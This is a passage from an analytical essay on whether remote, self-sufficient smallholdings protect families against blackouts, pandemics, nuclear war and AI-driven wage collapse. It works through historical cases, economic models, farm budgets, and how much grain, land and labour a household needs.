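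Death records point to a possible disadvantage of living in flats. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* found that deaths from chronic disease may rise more in places with many residents over 65 or many homes in multi-unit buildings. A flat can be hard to live in without lifts or running water. But people who live in flats may also be poorer or sicker, so moving a healthy family out of one might not improve its chances of survival much.

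The remote households in Puerto Rico mostly depended on the same grid as everybody else, so the survey is little evidence of how people on a farm with its own spring and food would have fared. They would have avoided weeks of carrying water. For someone who needed insulin or a breathing machine, the most useful addition would have been a solar panel with a battery.

### Closing the door in a pandemic

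The influenza pandemic of 1918 reached some of the most isolated places on Earth. On 7 November the steamer *Talune* arrived from Auckland at Apia, in Western Samoa, with sick passengers. The New Zealand officials who governed the islands let people ashore. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population.

American Samoa lay less than 100 kilometres away. Its governor, the naval officer John Poyer, heard about the epidemic by radio and quarantined arriving ships. Samoans patrolled the shore to stop boats from crossing between the islands. Nobody in American Samoa died of influenza.

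Western Samoa and American Samoa were both in the middle of the Pacific, and people in both grew or caught much of their own food. Western Samoa's isolation did not help once a ship with infected passengers had docked, and many people became too ill to gather the food around them. American Samoa did better because it closed its harbours in time. Its radio helped, because without it people might not have learned about the epidemic until the first sick visitor arrived.

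Small northern settlements suffered even more. The Moravian mission ship *Harmony* carried the disease to the coast of Labrador that autumn, and at Okak about 200 of some 260 people died. At Brevig Mission in Alaska, influenza killed 72 of about 80 residents within days. Shishmaref, another village on Alaska's Seward Peninsula, posted guards to turn travellers away and escaped the disease.

Isolation had probably left people in these settlements with less immunity from earlier infections. Almost everyone also fell ill at once, in a cold place where somebody had to fetch water, keep the fire going and feed the children. Some people probably died of cold, thirst or hunger when ordinary nursing might have saved them. A modern family that grew up in a city would bring its immunity to a farm, so its risk of infection would differ from Okak's. But if both parents fell ill in winter, with animals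 to feed and no neighbours nearby, they would face much the same practical problem.

A simple calculation shows how much a household's own contacts matter. Suppose each trip to town carries a 2 percent chance of bringing the disease home. A family that makes one trip a week for six months has a chance of

**1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 41 percent**

of infection. One trip a month lowers that to about 11 percent, and no trips at all would lower it to nearly zero if nobody visited. So a farm that lets a family go to town monthly instead of weekly gives it a real advantage. The advantage would disappear if infected people on the farm were about three and a half times as likely to die as infected people in town, for lack of nursing or a hospital.

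A city household with six months of food could also lower its risk by staying indoors, for the same reason. Isolation would be harder in a shared building, and the household would need running water. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19 might frighten power workers into staying home, causing the grid to fail for lack of maintenance. The farm's well and wood stove would then be far more useful.

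A household with food and water at home can isolate itself during a pandemic. Low technology does little directly, and people who live simply can still meet each other often. The Amish had many excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. An engineered disease could also spread for weeks before anyone noticed symptoms, so a family that waited for the news before isolating might already have caught it. A village or an island can at least watch for people arriving by road or sea, but one family cannot stop its neighbours from travelling, and it may need their help when someone breaks a leg.

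### Blast, fallout and lost sunlight

Distance protects very well against the blast and heat of a nuclear explosion. People 50 kilometres from a city struck by a typical modern warhead would almost certainly survive both, while many people near the centre would die at once.

Fallout can travel much further. An explosion close to the ground draws up soil, which comes down as radioactive dust, sometimes hundreds of kilometres downwind. The dose rate falls to roughly a tenth of its one-hour level after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. A family needs thick walls or earth around it, and enough food and water to stay inside for the first days or weeks. A deep basement in a town that the bombs missed could be safer than a wooden farmhouse whose owners had to go outside to water their cows.

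Sparsely populated areas can also contain targets. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos under farms and ranches in Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. An enemy would probably attack them with explosions near the ground, which produce the most local fallout. Rawles's American Redoubt includes Montana and Wyoming. The wind there would usually carry fallout east, so northern Idaho would be a better choice than eastern Montana.

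Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and dim the sun for years, causing a nuclear winter. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. In their worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot, the world's crops would provide about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war.

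Those totals assume that countries stop trading food. Scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to last. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found a much weaker effect on the climate. If a severe nuclear winter did come, a farm in Idaho or Wales would have summer frosts and less sunlight, just as the nearest city would, so moving there would not protect against either.

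The household would need stored food to get through the first failed harvests, and it could store rice just as well in town. A subsistence farmer who normally stores enough to last until the next harvest would run out within about a year. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's food reserves would last only four to seven months, so governments could not make up the shortage for long.

Low-technology farming might become useful later. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) considered a war that released 150 million tonnes of soot and shut down industry. They estimated that people who used working animals to plough existing fields and clear new ones could feed more than half the world's population by the fourth year, without fertiliser or machines. But people would still have to live through the first three years,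 and the estimate covers the whole world, including places much warmer than the farms that most families in Britain or the northern United States could buy. *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured* looks at more unusual foods for the same combination of disasters, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and calories from leaves killed by the cold.

Distance on a much larger scale could help. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing scenarios* (2022), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risks in New Zealand, looked for island nations that could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. They name Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most resilient. Islands would cool less than the middle of a continent because of the surrounding ocean, and four of the five are in the Southern Hemisphere, far from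 the most likely targets.

Even New Zealand might not cope easily. Boyd and Wilson found that it depends on trade, has weak points in its energy supply and cannot make some essential parts. They warn that society could break down quickly without better preparation. A person who moved there would need the country's farms, ports and government to keep working. Growing vegetables on a remote hillside would add much less protection than living in New Zealand does.

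### Dangers and protections

A nuclear war could cause several of these dangers at once, since it might destroy the grid and darken the sky. This section covers them separately because they call for different preparations.

| Danger | Remoteness | Self-sufficiency | Low technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network failures lasting hours or days | Makes little difference | A few days' supplies and some cash are enough | Avoids some inconvenience |
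| Regional blackout lasting months | Can hurt, because repairs and medical help may arrive later | Helps a great deal, especially with water | Hand tools keep working, but some patients need powered equipment |
| Wide blackout lasting a year or more | May keep hungry crowds away, but also puts hospitals out of reach | Helps most when outside food stops | Helps if the household already has the skills, seed and animals |
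| Pandemic | Helps if people strictly limit contact; can make illness deadlier if they do not | Makes it possible to stay closed off | Has little direct effect, and a radio gives useful warning |
| Nuclear blast | Gives strong protection if the home is far from targets | Makes no difference to the explosion | Makes no difference |
| Fallout | Depends on the wind and on nearby targets | Stored food and water let people stay under cover | Makes little difference |
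| Nuclear winter | Helps little within one northern country; some southern islands would do better | Stores help, but home harvests may fail | Working animals may help where crops still grow |

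## Does a small farm protect people whose work is automated?

Machines could also take over paid work without any catastrophe. Shops and utilities would keep running, but many people would have no wages. A household that owned its home and grew its own food would then need less money. The supply of land is also fixed, so land might hold its value while machines made most other things cheap. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes wealthy people buying working farms as a hedge against a system they helped build and no longer trust.

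### What has happened to jobs

Mass unemployment has not begun in the United States. The economy lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But unemployment was 4.0 percent, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

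The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force shrank by a million people over the year. Carbonaro quotes an economist who points to an ageing workforce and changes in immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Insurance companies, which employ many people to handle documents, have cut jobs for 13 months in a row, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason.

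In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, whether AI was already causing mass unemployment. Imas said any effect was hard to see. The one possible sign was slower growth in jobs for junior programmers. Imas works for an AI company, and AI systems have improved since June, but the November figures are consistent with what he said.

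Imas worries more about a slow decline. Automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators between 1920 and 1940, and most of the operators found other work at lower pay. A similar change would be hard to spot in the unemployment rate. Hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7 percent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less, though inflation can cause that without AI.

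Switching to a safer manual trade takes time. Ferdinandi (2026), a web developer, writes in *Life after coding* that he has considered plumbing and electrical work but expects he would need a handful of years to regain his present income. Farming is a less obvious refuge from automation than these trades. The share of American workers who farm has fallen from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now. Robots have milked cows since the 1990s, though people still pick most strawberries by hand.

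### How wages could fall below the cost of food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers what would happen if AI could do every job, including physical ones. Matthew Barnett treats such systems as extra workers. His model of the economy is

**Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1**

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AI together), K is capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker would add.

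Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the number of workers by 100 while everything else stays the same, wages fall to about 16 percent of their old level, because each worker has far fewer machines and much less land. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages fall only to 63 percent. Technology that was 1.6 times as productive would then cancel the loss.

Barnett thinks wages might stay high for many years, since AI would also speed up invention. But he doubts invention can continue forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding AI workers to the same land pushes wages down again.

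In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers died and the resulting shortage of labor raised wages again. AI workers need electricity rather than food, so this limit would disappear. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

Other economists get less definite results. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds that wages move towards the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, which might be high while chips are scarce. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that income from work can persist even as the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, if machines make the remaining human work productive enough. The dispute is largely about which of these changes would happen faster, and nobody has data on that yet.

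A common reply to Barnett is that people would still have a comparative advantage, so they could specialise in whatever they were least bad at and trade with the machines. Barnett accepts that both sides would gain from this trade, but the gain could still be too small to buy a day's food.

People without land also couldn't ignore the machines and just trade with each other. An unemployed plumber could fix a teacher's pipes in return for lessons, but both would still need food. If they could pay $500 a year to rent an acre for vegetables, and a company would pay $5,000 to put computers or solar panels on it, the owner would rent it to the company. Ten families who already owned enough land could feed themselves and trade as people did before, provided they turned down the company's money and could pay their taxes.

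Barnett's model is therefore a fairly good argument for owning land. With the same numbers, a hundredfold increase in labour and capital multiplies the rent on an acre by about 63. But an owner who could get that rent would usually be better off leasing out most of the land and buying food than farming by hand.

### Who else wants the land

Land does not always become more valuable when goods become cheap. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one automated good, one good in fixed supply (such as land), and a basic resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. In the model, total land rent is proportional to what is left after spending on the automated good.

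Suppose the economy has 100 units of the resource, 40 of which go on automated goods, and the constant is one half. Rent is then half of the remaining 60, or 30. If automation makes those goods so cheap that people spend only 30 on them, rent rises to 35. If people buy so much more at the lower price that they spend 50, rent falls to 25.

People can eat only so much, so cheaper food would probably free money for things they may never have enough of, such as computing or medicine. Song's numbers are hypothetical values for testing the theory, so they can't be used to decide whether to buy farmland. They do show that scarcity alone doesn't make farmland a good investment.

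For now, American farmland is getting more expensive. *American billionaires are showing off their farmland for elaborate hobbies* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that it averaged about $4,350 an acre in 2025, up 4.3 percent in a year, while cropland rents rose only 0.6 percent. Investors are buying farmland as protection against inflation, and AI companies want large sites for data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 36 acres in Iowa sold for $1.13 million, or about $31,400 an acre. The buyer, whose sons fatten cattle nearby, said growing crops alone would not be profitable at that price.

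*Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that developers offered Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, $60,000 an acre for 261 acres. He refused, and sold the development rights to a conservation trust for less than $2 million. An owner can refuse such an offer or sell at a high price, but a tenant may have to leave if the land is sold, and a family still saving for a farm may never be able to afford one. Rising land values can also raise an owner's property tax, though many states tax farmland based on what it can earn from farming.

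### A year on ten acres

Property tax is one of several costs that a smallholder must pay in money. For example, an American couple with no mortgage and no wages might owe it on a house and ten acres worth $250,000.

A small farm probably won't make much money. USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Household Well-being* (2026) forecasts that the median farm household will lose $1,161 on farming in 2026, while median farm household income from all sources will be about $113,000. Roughly 90 percent of farm families have someone working off the farm, according to AgInfo's *Farm Income Decline*. Only 43 percent of farms had positive net cash income in 2022, according to ATTRA's *Census of Agriculture Provides Insight on U.S. Farms and Ranches*. Many of the other farms belong to people who can afford a loss because they have jobs, so a couple who depended on their farm might try harder to make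 it profitable.

One column of the budget below uses the government's median. The other assumes that the couple sell $8,000 of eggs, lamb and vegetables and spend $4,000 on feed, seed, tools and vets. Property tax is 1 percent of the home's value, which is close to the American average. The remaining costs are guesses for a frugal couple.

| Yearly cash | Median farm result | Good sales |
|---|---|---|
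| Sales minus farm costs | −$1,161 | $4,000 |
| Property tax | −$2,500 | −$2,500 |
| House insurance and repairs | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Car and fuel | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Medical costs that insurance does not cover | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Clothes, phone, household goods and some food | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| **Gap** | **−$16,661** | **−$11,500** |

The government's farm figure probably includes some property tax already, so the first column may count a little of it twice.

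If wages fell without disappearing, one of the couple could cover the larger gap by working 16 hours a week at $20 an hour. With no wages at all, they would need about $417,000 in savings to cover that gap by drawing 4 percent a year, or $288,000 to cover the smaller one. A couple with that much money as well as a farm already have a good deal of protection against losing their jobs.

The budget also assumes that they get free health insurance through Medicaid, the public scheme for people with low incomes. Some states do not offer it to adults without children, however poor they are. A 2025 federal law also requires many recipients to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, and growing their own vegetables might not count. Employers' health plans cost an average of about $9,300 per person in 2025, and insurance for two at that price would more than double the gap.

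In *I wish you the best in the Offline*, Rupert (2026) wonders about the same costs for Chad Whitacre, who left the technology industry to live offline in a small town near Pittsburgh and make a magazine about religion. Rupert asks whether $10 magazines can pay for that life and what Whitacre will do about healthcare. Whitacre would have to sell about 1,700 copies a year to cover the larger gap, before paying for paper and postage.

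Better farm robots would make selling the surplus harder. If large automated farms pushed prices down by a quarter, the couple's $8,000 of sales would become $6,000. Their farm costs might stay at $4,000, so their profit would halve. Cheap food would help a family that buys it, but this couple would have put much of their money and time into producing it. Some customers might pay extra for eggs from a neighbour, but probably not enough of them to support every office worker who lost a job and started a small farm.

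### Land, shares or a city flat

The couple could instead buy a $150,000 house in a small town and put the other $100,000 into shares. American households spent an average of about $6,200 on groceries in 2024. If the farm would have supplied $5,000 of that food, the couple in town must spend $5,000 more on groceries, but they save $1,000 in property tax and can draw $4,000 a year from the shares. Their gap is $15,500, which is slightly smaller than on the median farm and $4,000 larger than on the farm with good sales. They also don't have to spend time farming.

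Automation might make the shares much more valuable. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, told Patel that machines productive enough to replace a lot of workers should also bring high returns on savings, so that "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people." If the couple could draw 10 percent a year, their gap would fall to $9,500, less than on either farm. But the profits could go to companies they don't own. Trammell thinks this risk is manageable for now, because private firms make up well under a fifth of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones.

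In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to live better after wages collapse, supported by small investments and government payments. They admit that people with almost no capital might starve, but think this unlikely in rich democracies, where welfare spending has grown for a century. They are recruiting for a company that wants to automate work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But that growth happened while governments relied heavily on taxing wages, and voters who no longer work might have less power to demand welfare.

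Imas worries about people who depend on a government cheque, because a new government could stop it. Owning shares or land would give them more independence, and land would also provide food. But owning either depends on courts that enforce property rights. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* proposes an "AI homestead" policy to help wage earners acquire assets, which would benefit people who could never afford a farm.

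Some writers favour moving closer to the technology. In *How I’m preparing for AGI and ASI* (2024), Alan Thompson, who writes a newsletter about AI, plans to live in a region centred on technology because he expects cities such as Shanghai and Los Angeles to get humanoid robots first. He also refuses to buy property because he thinks AI will soon bring better and freer ways to live. He says this is advice only for himself. Financial Samurai, a personal finance blog, also favours living in a technology region but recommends buying a home there, so that the owner profits when AI workers get rich and bid up prices.

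That bet could go wrong if AI companies later need fewer people. Patel points out that a house is valuable largely because it is near other people, which might matter much less in an economy run by machines. Thompson's plan has a different weakness, because a tenant who loses a job in Los Angeles still owes rent, and early access to a robot won't pay it. Getting new technology a year or two sooner could matter enormously to someone with a serious illness, but a healthy person could probably wait.

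Someone who still has a good job in a city can keep earning, save the difference and buy land later if wages start to collapse. Land may cost more by then. If today's average price doubled, ten acres would cost $43,500 more, which is less than three years of the larger cash gap in the budget.

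## What a household must grow, store and keep

The couple on ten acres could still buy whatever they did not grow. If the shops stayed empty for a year or more, a family would have to eat from its own land and stores. How much land that takes depends on how much the family eats, what it grows and how often the harvest fails.

### A tonne of grain

Suppose a family of four eats 9,000 kilocalories a day in total. The historian Bret Devereaux allows 8,830 for a peasant couple with a 14-year-old son and a 6-year-old daughter (*Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVa*, ACOUP, 2025). That is a lean diet, roughly a tenth below modern recommendations. Harris et al. (2014) estimate that English people in the 1380s, an unusually good decade, ate about 2,467 each, or nearly 9,900 for four.

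**9,000 kcal × 365 days ≈ 3.3 million kcal a year**

A kilogram of wheat has about 3,340 kilocalories, so the family needs 984 kg a year, or roughly a tonne.

If a hectare yields a tonne and the family keeps a fifth of it for seed, 0.8 tonnes are left to eat, so the family must sow 1.25 hectares to eat a tonne. Most premodern farmers also left part of their land unsown, or fallow, so that the soil could recover. With a third of the land fallow, the family needs about 1.9 hectares, or 4.6 acres.

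Those yields are round numbers. Premodern farmers measured a harvest by how many grains they got back for each one they sowed. Devereaux (2025), in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVb*, uses four for a bad year and eight for a good one, with seed rates from a Roman farming manual. Converted to hectares, his figures give these results for a family that needs a tonne:

| Wheat harvest | Left to eat per hectare | Hectares sown | Hectares including fallow |
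|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 800 kg | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| Good year (8 grains for 1) | 933 kg | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Fair year (6 for 1) | 667 kg | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Bad year (4 for 1) | 400 kg | 2.5 | 3.75 |

Modern wheat often yields more than the old varieties, even with old farming methods, but it still needs nutrients. Researchers at Rothamsted in England have grown wheat since 1843 on a plot that gets no manure or fertiliser, and it has yielded only about a tonne per hectare.

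Potatoes take less land. A kilogram has about 770 kilocalories, so the family would have to eat 4.3 tonnes a year, or nearly 12 kg a day. If a hectare yields ten tonnes and the family keeps two of them for planting, it needs 0.53 hectares. Irish farmers probably got about 15 tonnes per hectare before blight arrived in 1845, and at that yield the family would need a third of a hectare. But potatoes sprout or rot by the following summer, so the family can't store a surplus to cover a later bad harvest.

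### Stores for a bad year

Halving the harvest more than halves the food, because the family still has to keep back the same amount of seed.

| 1.25 hectares of wheat | Normal year | Half harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested | 1,250 kg | 625 kg |
| Kept for seed | 250 kg | 250 kg |
| Left to eat | 1,000 kg | 375 kg |

The family is 625 kg short, which is seven and a half months of food. Two such years in a row, or one complete crop failure, would require a reserve of 1,250 kg. A family living on potatoes would need about as much grain in reserve, because it would be short of the same share of its calories.

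A household that sows only what it needs never has a surplus to build this reserve. If it sowed a quarter more land, it would have 250 kg to spare in a normal year and would be only about 530 kg short in a bad one, so filling the store would take just over two normal harvests. Buying the grain before the first sowing is much easier, and 625 kg of wheat takes up less than a cubic metre.

The family has to keep its grain dry and protect it from weevils and rats. If pests and mould took 15 percent, the family would have to store 735 kg to end up with 625 kg. Devereaux notes that peasants could never store enough grain to retire on, because it spoiled or pests ate it. Dry wheat keeps for many years in sealed steel drums and plastic buckets, so a modern family can hold a far safer reserve than most peasants could, provided it buys the containers while factories still make them.

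### What peasants had

Most peasants farmed less land than a household needs by this calculation. Devereaux (2025) reports in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVc* that typical Roman holdings were about 3 to 6 acres, and that half the households in the French village of Saint-Thibery in 1460 had about 3 acres or less. He estimates that a 5.6-acre farm would supply his model family of four with between 41 and 96 percent of what it needed to survive, including a tax of one-tenth. A 3.8-acre farm would supply 27 to 64 percent.

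They made up the difference by farming extra land for a landowner, who took a share of the crop, often half. In some more recent arrangements that Devereaux cites, tenants kept less than a fifth when they supplied only their labour and the landlord supplied the seed, water and plough animals.

Devereaux's family could have worked about 30 acres, so it was short of land and had labour to spare. A family that leaves a city job today may have the opposite problem, since it can buy ten acres but has no experience of ploughing. If it ploughed all ten, left a third fallow and grew a mixture of wheat, barley and beans, Devereaux's yields would give it the equivalent of 870 to 2,030 kg of wheat. It would need about 1,070 kg, allowing a little extra for vegetables and other foods. Ten acres would therefore be plenty in a good year but too little in a bad one, even with no land set aside for pasture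 or firewood.

The family should buy fields that somebody already farms, because clearing woodland by hand means felling the trees, pulling or burning the stumps and digging out large stones to a depth of at least a foot. Peasant communities usually took generations to bring much new land into cultivation.

### Work and draught animals

Devereaux's labour estimates total 57 to 77 days of work per hectare of wheat, including threshing. Our 1.25 hectares would take one adult 71 to 97 days. This looks manageable, since Columella, the Roman source for many of Devereaux's numbers, counted 290 working days in a farmer's year.

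Farm work comes in bursts. Farmers around the Mediterranean ploughed and sowed their wheat in late autumn, and Columella allowed 30 days of rest afterwards. The harvest was another rush, because ripe grain falls from the ear or spoils in the rain. Women who did other work for most of the year then joined the men in the fields. Growing several crops spreads the work out. In Columella's calendar, farmers sow barley after wheat and can leave chickpeas until January or February.

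Those estimates also assume that animals pull the plough. A person who can dig 200 square metres a day would need more than 60 days to dig 1.25 hectares, and most of that work has to fit between one harvest and the next sowing. Digging half a hectare for potatoes takes about 27 days, which is one reason a household with only spades should rely more on potatoes than on wheat.

Hard digging also makes people hungrier. Someone who works in the fields all day needs about 4,000 kilocalories a day, according to Colorado State University's *Calorie Energy Balance*, which is 1,000 more than Devereaux allows the father in his family. A hundred such days would use another 30 kg of wheat a year, which a household could easily store. If that extra wheat has run out, the father must work shorter days just when the family most needs a good harvest.

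Oxen spare a household the digging but need feed all year. Most small farmers in the ancient world could not afford a plough team, though villages sometimes shared one, according to ACOUP's *Bread, How Did They Make It?* (2020). In Island Breath's *neo peasant farm in wessex* (2016), Chris Smaje, a writer and small-scale commercial vegetable grower, assumes that a hectare of grazing in south-west England will feed one cow and her calves. At that rate two oxen would need roughly two hectares, more than the family needs for its own wheat and fallow. Four households sharing a team would each have to spare about half a hectare and agree on whose field to plough first.

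Cooking, cleaning, carrying water, mending and looking after children take up much of the remaining time. ACOUP's *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVe* (2025) points out that this work was as necessary to a peasant household's survival as farming, and that women did most of it. They also had to make cloth. Devereaux estimates that the family of four needed nearly 14 square metres of it a year, even in a warm climate. A modern family that brings its existing clothes can go a long time without spinning or weaving.

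### Fat, water, wood and salt

A tonne of wheat has more than enough protein for four people, though beans improve its quality. Fat is harder to get. Nutritionists usually recommend getting at least 15 percent of energy from fat, which for this family means 150 grams a day. The wheat supplies only about 50 grams. A cow could fill the gap. Smaje hopes for 4,000 litres of milk a year from his hectare of grass, plus 90 kg of meat, though he says he has little experience of dairying. Even half that much milk would give the family about 200 grams of fat a day. Milk would also supply vitamin B12, which plants lack.

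The family needs perhaps 60 litres of water a day for drinking, cooking and basic washing, and a cow in milk may drink another 60 litres. Two people can carry that much from a nearby spring, but they could not carry enough to water a large garden, because an inch of water on 500 square metres comes to about 12,500 litres, or 625 buckets of 20 litres.

Peasants often gathered firewood from a common forest, but a household without access to one would have to own woodland. If a small, well-insulated house burns four tonnes of dry wood a year, and a hectare of trees grows about that much, the family needs a hectare. Adding land for the wheat and fallow, a cow, a quarter share in a plough team, and a house and garden brings the total to about 4.6 hectares, or a little over 11 acres. The family would need less land if it ate more potatoes.

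Four people eating 5 grams of salt each a day use about 7 kg a year, plus whatever they need for preserving meat. A family far from the sea would have trouble making salt after a catastrophe, but it can buy 20 years' supply cheaply beforehand and keep it in a dry cupboard.

Soil loses nutrients whenever people carry food away from it. A tonne of wheat contains roughly 20 kg of nitrogen. Beans and clover can replace the nitrogen from the air, which is why Columella's plan for a grain farm seems to give as much land to legumes as to wheat. They can't replace phosphorus, so the family has to return it in manure, ash and its own composted waste, and must compost the waste long enough to kill parasites.

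A household that has always bought its seed may not discover the problems of saving it until it has nothing to plant. Wheat, barley and beans mostly pollinate themselves, so a family can keep part of the crop and sow it. Carrots, onions and cabbages usually flower in their second year, so somebody must keep the best plants alive through the winter instead of eating them. Squashes cross readily with other varieties nearby, so their seed may not produce the same squash.

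### How long a beginner needs

Alexis Lathem, a writer who had lived mostly in cities, moved in with a man who was already raising sheep and chickens on three acres in Vermont. The couple gradually took up vegetables, bees and maple syrup. In Resilience's *'The countryside cannot be made a sacrifice zone for the city'* (2026), Lathem recalls having an idea of country life that came partly from *Anna Karenina* and did not include late blight, which destroys potatoes and tomatoes, or newborn lambs dying in the writer's arms. The couple farm part-time, so a lost crop did not leave them hungry.

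Nobody seems to have measured how long a city family takes to become reliable farmers. A grain farmer gets one attempt a year, so learning is slow. A keen beginner might grow decent potatoes and beans by the second or third year, but I expect grain and livestock to take five years or more. Good early results may also be misleading. If one year in five is bad, a family has about an even chance of not seeing one in its first three years. A family that moved in May 2026 to meet Rawles's deadline would have missed much of the spring sowing and eaten mostly bought food that winter.

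A household that depends on one crop can lose nearly everything to one disease or a dry summer. Devereaux's farmers grew barley partly because it tolerates drought better than wheat. But growing a variety of crops takes more land, since wheat produces about 50 percent more calories per acre than beans and 35 percent more than barley. Farmers in Malawi face a similar choice today. In *Nutrition Demand, Subsistence Farming, and Agricultural Productivity*, Gordeev (2022) found that those with the smallest farms concentrate on staple crops they eat themselves, while those with medium-sized farms grow a wider range. A newcomer who buys too little land may therefore have to rely on one crop despite knowing the danger.

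Injuries do the most damage at harvest. If one person with a sickle can cut a tenth of a hectare a day, two adults need about six days to cut the family's wheat. If one breaks a wrist, the other needs more than twelve days, and a week of rain could ruin what is still standing. Neighbours can save the crop if they have finished cutting their own.

Grain stored damp can heat up and turn mouldy within weeks. Hungry people may also eat their seed, which gets them through the winter but leaves them without a harvest the next summer. A sensible household would keep a second year's seed in another building or with a neighbour, so that one fire or rat infestation could not destroy both lots.

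### Which technologies to keep

It makes more sense to judge each device by what it does for the household and how long it will work without replacement parts than to reject all technology. A strict ban would be hard to follow, since even a good spade comes from a steelworks.

| Technology | Main use | Likely life without new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tools | Digging, cutting and repairs | Decades, if someone can sharpen blades and make handles |
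| Solar panel and pump | Water for people, animals and crops | 25 years or more for the panel, perhaps 5 to 10 for the pump |
| Antibiotics | Infected wounds, pneumonia | Often years past the printed date for dry tablets; about two weeks for liquids once mixed |
| Vaccines | Tetanus, measles and other diseases | About 10 years of protection against tetanus, usually a lifetime against measles |
| Printed books | Farming, repairs, first aid | Decades, if they stay dry |
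| AI model on a laptop | Diagnosis and advice without the internet | Perhaps 5 to 10 years, until the laptop fails |

These lifetimes are rough estimates, and hard use or bad luck can shorten them. A spare pump would cost little compared with a farm and might double the time the household has running water. If the pump fills a tank during the day, the system doesn't need a battery, which might wear out well before the panel. Lifting those 12,500 litres of garden water by 20 metres takes about 1.7 kilowatt-hours with a fairly inefficient pump. A 200-watt panel can supply that in two sunny days. A family that refuses the panel has to carry the 625 buckets or accept a smaller harvest in a drought.

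Medicine is the strongest reason not to refuse all modern technology. The bacteria that cause tetanus live in soil and manure and can enter through a small cut. Tetanus often kills people who cannot get to a hospital. A booster before the move protects an adult for about ten years and needs no upkeep. Without reliable refrigeration, the family could not store vaccines, so children born after supplies stopped would go unvaccinated.

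Antibiotics can remain usable after their expiry date. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested medicines from military stockpiles, 88 percent of the batches were still good at least a year past that date, and the average extension beyond it was more than five years. The medicines had been kept in sealed packages in controlled storage, so they would not last as long in a hot farmhouse attic. The household also needs to know which drug treats which infection, because the wrong one can do harm and uses up the supply.

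A household can consult books or an AI model stored on its own computer. The model can help identify an illness from its symptoms or suggest why a cow has stopped eating, which is much quicker than searching a shelf of manuals. Its answers can sound certain and still be wrong, so the family should check anything dangerous against a printed source. A model on a laptop that never connects to a network can't reveal where the family lives, and giving it up would do nothing to stop an AI takeover elsewhere, though people who fear AI may not want one in the house.

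Doing without technology protects a household mostly because it then doesn't depend on a supply that might fail. A household that owns a pump but can also carry water has the same protection. It loses very little when the pump breaks, and until then it gets years of better harvests.

### Smaje and Monbiot

Smaje's case for small farms goes well beyond one household. He expects the world to have far more of them, and says in Front Porch Republic that he argues for this because he thinks it inevitable, not because he especially wants it. His reason is that sunlight, the older source of energy, is spread thinly over the Earth, so farming people lived scattered across the land until fossil fuels made it possible to carry food into huge cities and replace farm workers with machines. He writes in GMWatch's *How not to feed the world* that fossil fuels still supply 86 percent of the world's energy,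 and he doubts that clean electricity can replace them at the same scale. He would prefer people to move towards local farming that uses more labour and less energy, instead of waiting for cities to fail.

To show that small farms can produce enough, Smaje cites a study in The Ecologist's *The peasant food web* which found that farms of up to 10 hectares grow 55 percent of the world's food calories on 40 percent of its farmland. On those figures, small farms produce about 1.8 times as many calories per hectare as larger ones. But many of the world's small farms are in warm, wet parts of Asia, where farmers can harvest two or three crops a year and often use manufactured fertiliser. A family in Vermont or Wales can therefore learn very little from the comparison about farming without manufactured fertiliser.

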